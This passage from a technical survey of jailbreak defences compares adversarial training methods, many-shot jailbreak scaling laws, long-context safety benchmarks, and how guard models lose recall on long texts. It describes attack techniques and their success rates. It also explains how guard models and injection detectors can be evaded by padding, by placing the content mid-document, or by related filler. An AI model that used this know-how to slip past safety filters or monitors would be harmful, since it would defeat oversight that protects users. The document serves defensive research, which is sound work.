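Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$, but parts of their procedure suggest that it is large. The filter keeps 16 of every 1,000 prompts, so prompts that pass have a total probability of about 0.016 before filtering and 1 afterwards. The two distributions are therefore about 0.98 apart, and at most one of them can be close to the real distribution. If that is the unfiltered one, the theorem does not apply to the prompts used in training.

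The other assumptions do not match the training either. Without the caps, the loss can fall outside the range from $-B$ to $B$. The theorem also averages over the true distribution of harmful answers, whereas the training answers cover 100 behaviours, so the bound does not cover other harmful topics. The bound is a reason to look for a better generator, but it does not guarantee that the trained models are robust.

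Hu and colleagues limited training sequences to 128 tokens. If 30% of the real prompts that lead to harmful answers are longer than that, the training distribution gives those prompts a total probability of 0 instead of 0.3, so $\varepsilon$ in the bound is at least 0.3 however well the generator writes short prompts.

### Results of distributional training

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench with five attacks. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly garbled spellings of a request, a direct attack, which samples 1,000 answers to the unchanged request, and an inpainting attack, which uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. "Best of all" is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. The table also gives the share of XSTest requests answered. All figures are percentages.

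| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Best of all | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
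| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Distributional | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

Distributional training, which combines continuous training with diffusion prompts, had by far the lowest best-of-all rate on both models. On Llama3-8B, continuous training alone left the model vulnerable to inpainting. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbations removed most of that vulnerability but left the model vulnerable to best-of-N. Each method alone had a best-of-all rate of 88%, compared with 36% for the combination.

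Training on more prompts per behaviour also helped. In a separate series of runs on Llama3-8B, inpainting succeeded 54% of the time when training used one diffusion prompt per behaviour and 22% when it used 16. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table, probably because the models in this series refused more readily, answering about 40% of the XSTest requests instead of 46%.

The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much as their number. After training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, inpainting still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to elicit harm. But the filter also selects prompts that this particular model is vulnerable to, so the comparison does not separate data-specific weaknesses from model-specific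 ones.

Llama3-8B became more robust but also refused more harmless requests, answering 66% of those in XSTest before training and 46% afterwards. Continuous training without the diffusion prompts lowered this rate just as much, so the diffusion prompts do not seem to be the cause. The circuit-breaker model's high XSTest score is weak evidence that it avoids wrong refusals, because its developers trained it on XSTest. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama3-8B lost at most one percentage point, while Qwen2.5-14B lost between 1.6 and 4.6 points.

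The true increase in refusals of harmless requests may be larger. Dékány and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report similar XSTest scores for Llama3-8B after training with MixAT and GCG, 47.6% and 45.6% respectively. For the original model, however, they report 98% and 66%. Training therefore made the model refuse about another 50% of the harmless requests by the first measurement, and about another 20% by the second.

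### How unfamiliar the test attack was

The large advantage of distributional training depends on the inpainting attack, which partly resembles the training data. The test requests are new, but a diffusion model generates the prompts in the same way as it did for training.

The published rates allow a rough comparison without inpainting. The share of requests that any of the other four attacks broke must be at least the highest of the four rates and at most their sum. This gives the following ranges, in per cent:

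| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 13–17 | 14–34 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4–10 | 5–7 |
| Distributional | 8–18 | 5–8 |

On Llama, distributional training roughly matches continuous training, and MixAT is probably slightly better than both. On Qwen, distributional training clearly beats continuous training and matches MixAT. The evidence that distributional training generalises better than MixAT comes entirely from inpainting.

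Inpainting is still a legitimate attack, and a defence that lowers its success rate from 98% to 32% is useful. The result also shows that a worst-case score over a fixed list of attacks can miss stronger ones. In Dékány and colleagues' test, at least one attack succeeded against MixAT with GCG on 15% of requests. One new attack raised that figure to 77%. The 36% for distributional training could rise similarly if someone tries a different generator.

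Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails against inpainting because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This explanation seems incomplete, since only 10% of the training samples in that version contain GCG suffixes, while 45% are fluent paraphrases written with general persuasion strategies. Those paraphrases look more like data-specific prompts, but they may cover a different part of natural language from the one that the diffusion model samples.

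Hu and colleagues motivate their method with two failures, past-tense requests and translations, but they do not test it on either of these or on long inputs.

### Perturbations without a target

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another group, compares distributional training with its own method on seven attacks that do not come from a diffusion model. These include GCG, translation into other languages, and an attack that hides the request in code. The paper reports the judge's average harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, instead of a success rate. The averages over the seven attacks are calculated from these scores.

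| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Code attack | Llama-3-8B, average | Code attack | Mistral-7B, average | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.4 | 23.3 | 15.7 | 22.3 | 50.8 | 25.9 |
| Latent | 10.2 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Refusal-feature | 8.9 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 22.3 |
| Distributional | 8.7 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 21.4 |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 |

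Distributional training was only slightly better than latent training here, and neither did much against the code attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, latent training lowered the score for translated requests from 15.8 to 6.4 and distributional training lowered it to 6.0, so translation was not a special weakness of the older method. These runs come from a competitor and used different training data, so they do not settle how well distributional training can work, but they suggest that its large lead depends on the inpainting attack.

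The target-free method does not search for a perturbation that produces a particular harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that such a search keeps finding the same kind of failure, in which the model simply complies. They instead learn a set of $K$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length 1, and add one at a time, scaled by a fixed strength, to the activations of an early layer. For each vector they measure $c_k$, the average change it causes at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. These changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search solves

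$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\;\|C\|_*\quad\text{with}\quad \|v_k\|_2=1$$

The nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is higher when the changes are larger and when they point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of 1.41, and two at right angles give 2. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

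The search for vectors uses no example jailbreaks, yet some of the vectors made the model answer in code, in another language or while playing a role. These vectors may explain the large improvement on the code attack. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training it with all 512. Both worked better than latent training with a single direction, so the variety of the vectors seems to have mattered more than their number.

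On Llama-3-8B, the target-free model wrongly refused 20% of harmless borderline requests, compared with 27% after distributional training and 10% before either kind of training. The 20% figure may be too low, because the group's training data included other borderline requests from the same collection as the test.

*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a related defence that also simulates jailbroken activations without knowledge of any attack strategy. It changes activations at inference time to steer the model towards refusing jailbreaks.

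### Training against an attacker that adapts

Wang and colleagues started instead from known attacks. They had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks and gave them to a second language model, the attacker. The attacker tried the strategies on a circuit-breaker model, examined its failed attempts, and revised the strategies or proposed new ones. Some of its successful prompts combined several techniques. The researchers then trained the defended model to refuse the prompts that had worked, and repeated the process.

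The attacker's success rate was the share of 100 new requests for which at least one of eight prompts worked. It rose from 55% to 73% in the first round, and training the defended model then cut it to 4%. In the second round, the attacker reached only 9%, and further training reduced that to 7%. Prompts based on fiction or role-play made up about a quarter of the successful ones in the first round and less than 5% in the second.

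Wang and colleagues call these unseen attacks, but the defended model had trained on the same attacker's successful prompts for other requests. Attacks from outside the ten papers are a better test. One of them, which combines a hand-written template with an automated search, succeeded 100% of the time before training, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The first round had nearly defeated the attacker whose prompts were used in training, but it barely helped against this different type of attack.

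Even these figures are uncertain because they depend on a rule-based judge. According to a language-model judge, the original circuit-breaker model resisted most of these attacks.

### Assumptions about the next attack

No training set can contain every future jailbreak, so each method relies on some assumption about how a new one will resemble the old.

| Training | Source of the training attacks | Assumption about a new attack |
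|---|---|---|
| Continuous and latent | Perturbed embeddings or activations of plain requests | It affects the model much as one of these perturbations does |
| MixAT | Perturbed paraphrases | It rewords the request, or acts like a perturbed rewording |
| Distributional | Perturbed prompts from a diffusion model | It is text that a harmful answer would naturally follow |
| Adaptive attacker | Revised and combined strategies from published attacks | It varies or recombines known strategies |
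| Target-free | Many dissimilar changes to early activations | It changes the model's behaviour in a way that one of these directions also does |

The assumption behind distributional training is, in principle, the most promising for long inputs. A harmful answer would naturally follow a prompt with hundreds of harmful demonstrations, or a harmful request at the end of a long document, so a generator that represented such prompts in proportion to their real frequency would include them in training. The existing generator cannot produce them because it is limited to 128 tokens.

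The adaptive attacker depends on the contents of its ten source papers. One of them described an attack that fills a long prompt with demonstrations, so the attacker had access to it. However, Wang and colleagues did not include that attack among the six known ones they tested against the defended model.

MixAT and the target-free method have no obvious way to simulate long attacks. A paraphrase is usually about as long as the original request, and adding the same vector at every token of a short prompt doesn't make the prompt longer. Both methods could still help against long attacks if those attacks cause the same internal changes as short ones.

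## Long prompts and the model's own refusals

The defences described so far were trained on short prompts. Other researchers have measured how a model's refusals change when its prompt is lengthened with harmful demonstrations, ordinary documents or more turns of conversation.

### A power law in the number of demonstrations

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how refusal changes with the number of demonstrations of harmful answers in the prompt. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect, but 256 consistently elicited harmful answers. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens.

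An attack success rate reveals little while it is close to zero, so they also tracked a loss, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer. The lower this loss, the more likely the harmful answer. With $n$ demonstrations in the prompt, it follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)\big] = C\,n^{-a}+K$$

$C$ sets the overall level of the loss, the exponent $a$ sets how fast the loss falls as the number of demonstrations grows, and $K$ is the floor it approaches. If $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope $-a$ and an intercept determined by $C$.

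The same kind of curve appeared for models from several companies and for harmless tasks such as trivia questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the jailbreak works through ordinary in-context learning. Larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

The distinction between $C$ and $a$ matters a good deal for a defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful answer is a single word and that $C=8$, $a=0.5$ and $K=0$. With 64 demonstrations, the loss is $8/\sqrt{64}=1$, so the harmful answer has a probability of about 37%. If safety training doubles $C$ to 16, the loss at 64 demonstrations rises to 2 and the probability falls to about 14%. At 256 demonstrations, however, the loss is back to 1, so an attacker can cancel the effect of doubling $C$ by making the prompt four times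 as long.

Doubling $C$ multiplies the required number of demonstrations by $2^{1/a}$. This factor is 4 for $a=0.5$ but only 2 for $a=1$, so the same increase in $C$ helps less when the model learns quickly from its prompt. Halving the exponent would help far more. With $C=8$ and $a=0.25$, the prompt would need 4,096 demonstrations to bring the loss down to 1.

### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, which made harmful answers to short prompts less likely, but neither method reduced the exponent.

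They then trained specifically against this attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired harmless answers with attack prompts of up to ten demonstrations, and tested the model on up to 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten demonstrations had the same result, and the floor $K$ did not shift significantly in either case. Some of the protection therefore carried over to prompts three times as long as the longest in training, but further demonstrations still weakened the refusals.

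When Anil and colleagues placed a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 demonstrations, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding demonstrations of refusals lowered it only to 54%. They did not measure how the warning affects ordinary requests.

A later experiment did flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks and ordinary conversations. The attacks came from two datasets, one of harmful questions and one in which the demonstrations insult the user. The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the largest number of demonstrations tested. A negative slope means the harmful answer still becomes more likely as the number of demonstrations grows.

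| Test data | Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same dataset as in training | 48 | 44 | 2 | −0.011 |
| Insults, same dataset as in training | 48 | 96 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Harmful questions, second dataset | 48 | 29 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third dataset | 28 | 21 | 4 | 0.002 |

The slope stayed clearly negative only on the first dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work again on that dataset at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens.

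The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples in its prompt. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' answers in long ordinary conversations, it chose the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the disagreement with Anil and colleagues to the variety of their training prompts, half of which presented the demonstrations in altered formats. They report that without the altered formats, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

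The lengths of the training prompts may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers, or 8 to 65 insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their flat slopes show that protection can hold across the lengths covered in training and carry over to new harmful questions, but not that it extends to longer prompts.

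### Two readings of the slope

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, suggest a reason why safety training might leave the slope alone. They treat a language model as if it were weighing up hypotheses about which task it is performing. In the case of two hypotheses, harmful answers ($h$) and safe answers ($s$), the odds of the harmful one after $n$ demonstrations are

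$$\frac{\rho_h}{\rho_s}\left(\frac{P_h}{P_s}\right)^{kn}$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_s$ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, $P_h$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities that each assigns to a harmful demonstration, and $k$ measures how much the model learns from each one. Safety training can lower the prior $\rho_h$ without touching the second factor, which grows with every demonstration.

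Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, $k=1$, and $P_h$ is twice $P_s$. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the two hypotheses about equally likely. If training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, it takes 20 demonstrations to reach that point. Under this law, lowering the prior odds adds a fixed number of demonstrations, whereas increasing $C$ under the power law multiplies the number needed.

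This pattern fits what Arora and colleagues found when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the estimated prior for harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. The Bayesian law extrapolated better than the power law on small models trained from scratch on synthetic data. On seven real language models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, so it is unclear which law a defender should use to predict failures on much longer prompts.

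The synthetic experiments are also compatible with the result of Ackerman and Panickssery. Enough fine-tuning changed the small models' priors and also made them less able to reproduce the unwanted behaviour at all. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress it. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation on instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, to have the same effect in real models.

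The success of many-shot attacks may depend more on the length of the prompt than on the number of demonstrations. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* lengthened its prompts by adding demonstrations, so the two increased together. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared prompts of the same length that contained different numbers of demonstrations. The attack success rate depended mainly on length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens, while the number of demonstrations affected only how early the rise began. Some of the apparent learning from demonstrations could therefore be models refusing less often when prompts are very long, whatever the prompts contain.

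### Harmless documents

The cleanest way to test whether prompt length affects refusals is to add harmless text. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that longer harmless context raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It lowered the rate slightly for Mistral-7B.

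A larger benchmark, *LongSafety* by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (another group has used the same name for its work), uses realistic tasks instead of attacks. Each of its 1,543 cases combines web text averaging 5,424 words with an instruction that is likely to lead to an unsafe answer, such as a request to summarise methods of obtaining personal data for illegal use. Workers collected the documents and wrote the instructions by hand. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with a different role, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set of 500.

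Lu and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Every model gave a smaller share of safe answers with the document than with the instruction alone, but the two scores are not directly comparable. In the test with the document, they ran each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. A model could therefore score lower even if the document had no effect on its overall rate of safe answers.

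If a model fails 10% of cases in each order, this scoring rule could reduce its score from 90% to no lower than 80%, because at most 20% of cases fail in at least one order. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the published short scores. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe in both orders with document | Minimum if the document had no effect |
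|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 48.4 |

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scoring rule could account for nearly all of the drop, but only if the failures in the two orders occurred on almost entirely different cases. That is unlikely, so the document probably lowered their scores somewhat too. The rule cannot explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores were about 35 percentage points below the minimum.

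Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can be safe on short inputs without being safe on long ones. Their scores support this especially for open models. The correlation between short and long scores (calculated here from the published rates) is 0.75 across all 16 models, 0.93 among the eight closed models and 0.21 among the eight open ones. Among the open models, Llama-3.1-8B had the second-best short score and the second-worst long score. A developer who tests an open model only on short requests therefore learns very little about how it will respond to the same requests with a document attached.

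Two smaller experiments separate the effect of a document's length from the effect of its content. Lu and colleagues paired 400 instructions with random words, unrelated documents or the original, relevant documents, all of the same length. The four models they tested were least safe with the relevant documents. Shah and colleagues likewise found that unrelated text weakened refusals much less than related text.

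In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and shortened them to different lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. For these two models, the presence of relevant text seems to cause the problem, and one or two pages are enough.

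This suggests that dilution is not the only way long prompts weaken refusals, because if it were, random words would do as much harm as a relevant document. A related document can also make a request look like ordinary work on a text, or supply material that the model only has to rearrange. In either case, training on longer prompts would help only if the added text resembled the documents people attach.

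### Safety training with long examples

The other *LongSafety*, by Huang and colleagues, is the dataset of 17,000 long training examples, which covers eight tasks. In five of the tasks, the context is harmless but the question is harmful. In two, part of the context is harmful, and in one, all of it is. Each example ends with a safe answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They built a separate test to measure the effect, with about 1,000 multiple-choice questions and contexts averaging 41,900 tokens. The answer options distinguish a model that has missed the harmful content from one that has noticed it but still chooses an unsafe answer.

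Training on the long examples improved the models' scores on this test and their safety on short inputs, without lowering their general performance. The gains extended to tasks absent from the training data and to contexts longer than those in training. This is some evidence that the training generalises across length, although the training examples were already very long.

Huang and colleagues tested what the long context itself adds by making a short version of their dataset, with the same questions and answers but no long context. They mixed it with ordinary long-context training data, so that the model learned safe answers from short examples and how to handle long inputs from harmless ones. This mixture improved long-context safety less than the full dataset did, which suggests that safety training does not carry over fully from short to long inputs. Mixtures with two established sets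 of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, also brought only limited gains.

The questions and answers were the same, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. But some of the questions depend on the missing text and make less sense without it, so the short version may also have been a worse dataset.

Lu and colleagues point out that the test, which has models choose a safe option from a list, is easier to score than free answers but does not show what a model would write. A model could learn to pick the safest-looking option and still comply when it has to answer in its own words. Running the fine-tuned models on Lu and colleagues' open-ended benchmark would test this.

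### Long conversations

A prompt also grows as a conversation continues. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which experienced human testers attacked defended models through an ordinary chat interface. Up to three people attempted each request in turn, for at most 30 minutes each. The table compares their success rates with those of six automated single-message attacks, as percentages of 240 HarmBench requests.

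| Defence | Best automated attack | Any automated attack | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa, which trains on the model's outputs | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet, a closed system | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they are not directly comparable with the others. On the three open defences, people's success rates were 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the rate for all the automated attacks combined. Low success rates for automated attacks were therefore a poor guide to how well these defences would resist a determined person. The ranking based on automated attacks was also unreliable, since Cygnet looked stronger than circuit breakers against those attacks but did worse against people.

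The test does not show how much of this came from the length of the conversations. The dataset Li and colleagues released contains 2,912 messages in 537 successful conversations, an average of 5.4 messages each, so most were probably short for a long-context model. The human testers could also change their approach after a refusal, which most of the automated attacks could not do in the same way. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of figures. A fairer test of length would limit the same testers to one message, then five, then twenty.

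More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps and accumulate a long record of instructions, actions and results. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added text to agents' prompts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often once the added text reached a certain length.

A model that can no longer follow a long prompt may refuse without having recognised any harm, so more refusals do not necessarily mean more safety. Grok 4 Fast performed much worse at 100,000 tokens, although its developer says it accepts up to 2 million. A plain refusal rate also does not distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that refuses halfway through a task, when it may already have taken harmful steps. *When Refusals Fail* concludes that safety measures developed for one model in long contexts may not transfer easily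 to others.

### Demonstrations and optimised suffixes

The power law is consistent with the square-root rule because the two results measure different things. According to the square-root rule, training on short adversarial suffixes can protect a model against much longer ones.

In the regression theory behind the square-root rule, the attacker shifts the inputs of extra examples by a limited amount and leaves their labels unchanged. An added demonstration in a many-shot prompt is more like an undistorted example of a different task. Take the simplified transformer from that theory and give it ten examples of the rule $y=2x$, followed by 30 of the rule $y=-2x$, with every $x$ equal to 1 or −1. For a query of 1 and a weight of $A=1$, it predicts

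$$\frac{10\cdot 2+30\cdot(-2)}{40}=-1$$

The second rule determines the prediction because it has more examples. In the theory, adversarial training makes the model robust by shrinking $A$. Halving $A$ changes the prediction to −0.5, whose sign still matches the second rule, so a decision based only on the sign would stay the same.

A language model can ignore an unreadable suffix and lose little, but ignoring all demonstrations would remove an ability that people use all the time. So it has to learn which demonstrations not to follow. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment suggests that a model can learn this, at least over the lengths used in training.

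The two results are also more similar than they first appear. In the corollary that yields the square-root rule, the length-dependent part of the risk bound is proportional to $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$. For a trained model, this part still grows with the square of the attack length, so the square-root rule does not require the slope to become flat. Training on longer attacks lowers the whole curve but leaves the exponent at 2, much as fine-tuning raised $C$ and left $a$ unchanged.

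The same question can be put to demonstrations. Suppose that training on $n_{\text{train}}$ demonstrations raises $C$ in proportion to $n_{\text{train}}^{\,b}$, and that $K$ is zero. Keeping the loss constant against $n_{\text{test}}$ demonstrations then requires

$$n_{\text{train}}\propto n_{\text{test}}^{\,a/b}$$

A square-root rule would hold if $b$ were twice $a$. With $a=0.5$, $C$ would have to double whenever the number of demonstrations in training doubled. Neither many-shot training experiment provides an estimate of $b$, because Anil and colleagues used a single limit of ten demonstrations, and Ackerman and Panickssery mixed all their lengths in one training set. An experiment could estimate $b$ by training separate copies of a model on up to 5, 10, 20 and 40 demonstrations and testing each on several hundred.

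## Tests of guard models as the text grows longer

A guard model judges text separately from the model it protects, so it could still catch a harmful request when a long prompt has weakened that model's refusals. But most developers train and test guard models on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues measured how 13 openly available guard models perform as the text grows from one page to the length of a novella.

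### The test texts

The test passages came from 17 public benchmarks and were labelled safe or unsafe. Some are prompts and others are answers. Most are short, with the source benchmarks averaging 8 to 182 words for prompts and 60 to 272 words for answers. Added neutral text brought each passage to a total of 256, 512, 1,024 words and so on, up to 32,768. The passage stood at the beginning, at the end, or at one of three points in between.

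The neutral text came from English Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues cut it into chunks, ran several guard models on every chunk, and discarded any chunk that at least one model flagged. Each passage appears once among randomly chosen chunks and once among chunks on a related topic. This gives 30,400 texts, with 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe at each length.

They drew the passages separately for each length, so small differences between lengths could be due to chance. *MINE* (2026) describes a stricter test design for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document a model will read. The design pairs each of 694 short samples with an expanded version, and the expanded versions average about 4,000 words.

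### Fewer unsafe texts flagged

The table shows results for eight of the guard models, in per cent.

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe texts passed, 256 words | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
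| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 | 85.0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Across the 15 rows of the full results, which list two models in both a strict and a loose setting, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. The share of safe texts that passed rose by an average of 1.3 points. The study's text gives this change as a fall, but the rates in its table average to a rise. Longer text therefore mostly makes guard models more likely to answer "safe".

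At the greatest length, WildGuard flagged two of the 2,200 unsafe texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still flagged more than two thirds. Reasoning before giving a verdict does not seem to explain GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's result, since two other guards that reason lost 44 and 63 points.

WildGuard's result partly reflects a formatting failure. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error, whether the text was safe or unsafe. The four models that passed fewer safe texts at the greatest length are also the four that often gave no readable verdict. An operator who blocked every text without a readable verdict would therefore catch more unsafe texts than the table shows, without adding to the false alarms already counted there.

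Recall recovered slightly in three models at the longest lengths, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic. Nemotron Guard V2's recall rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, and its successor V3 and Llama Guard 4 also gained a little over the last doubling in length.

### Dilution and length itself

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also ran the guard models on texts made up only of copies of the unsafe passage. Adding copies makes the text longer without diluting the unsafe content.

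The next table gives average unsafe recall in per cent, without the two loose settings.

| Text around the passage | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

Length alone can explain the loss that occurs in both sets, but not the additional 33 points lost with neutral text. By this estimate, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the fall.

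The split is approximate because it assumes that the two effects add together. Repetition is also an imperfect control. A text with 256 copies of the same paragraph is unlike ordinary training data, which could make a guard model less accurate and exaggerate the effect of length. But the model also has 256 chances to detect the harmful content, which could hide some of the effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest causes for the remaining 17.9 points, such as limited context windows and token positions beyond those seen in training. ShieldGemma is a likely example, since it flagged nothing at 16,384 words or more and its underlying model, Gemma 2, has a context window of 8,192 tokens. Longer inputs can also hurt performance within the length a model supports. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five language models did 13.9% to 85% worse on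 mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could perfectly retrieve the relevant information.

### The filler and the position of the passage

Recall depends on the content of the filler as well as the share of harmful words. Guard models flagged 1.7 to 4.5 points more of the unsafe passages, depending on length, when the surrounding Wikipedia text was on a related topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard model sensitive to the risky subject. Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect on refusals, which related documents weakened more than unrelated ones did.

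They also retested six of the guard models with other text in place of English Wikipedia. Between the shortest and longest texts, average recall fell by 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia text.

The kind of text surrounding an injected instruction can strongly affect a prompt injection detector's score. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the detector ProtectAI-v2 gave a harmlessly worded injected instruction an attack score of 0.523 on its own and 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score, although it diluted the instruction just as much. Another detector, Prompt Guard 2, scored the instruction near zero with or without surrounding text, so length did not cause its failure.

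Harmless context can change verdicts in ordinary use too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on requests and answers with retrieved documents added, as in systems that look up sources before answering. The documents changed the verdict on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of answers on average, and most changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Guard models detected harmful passages more easily at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. For answers, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and detection was best at the beginning. An average over all positions therefore overstates how well a guard model detects harmful content in the middle of a long document.

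### Attention to the harmful passage

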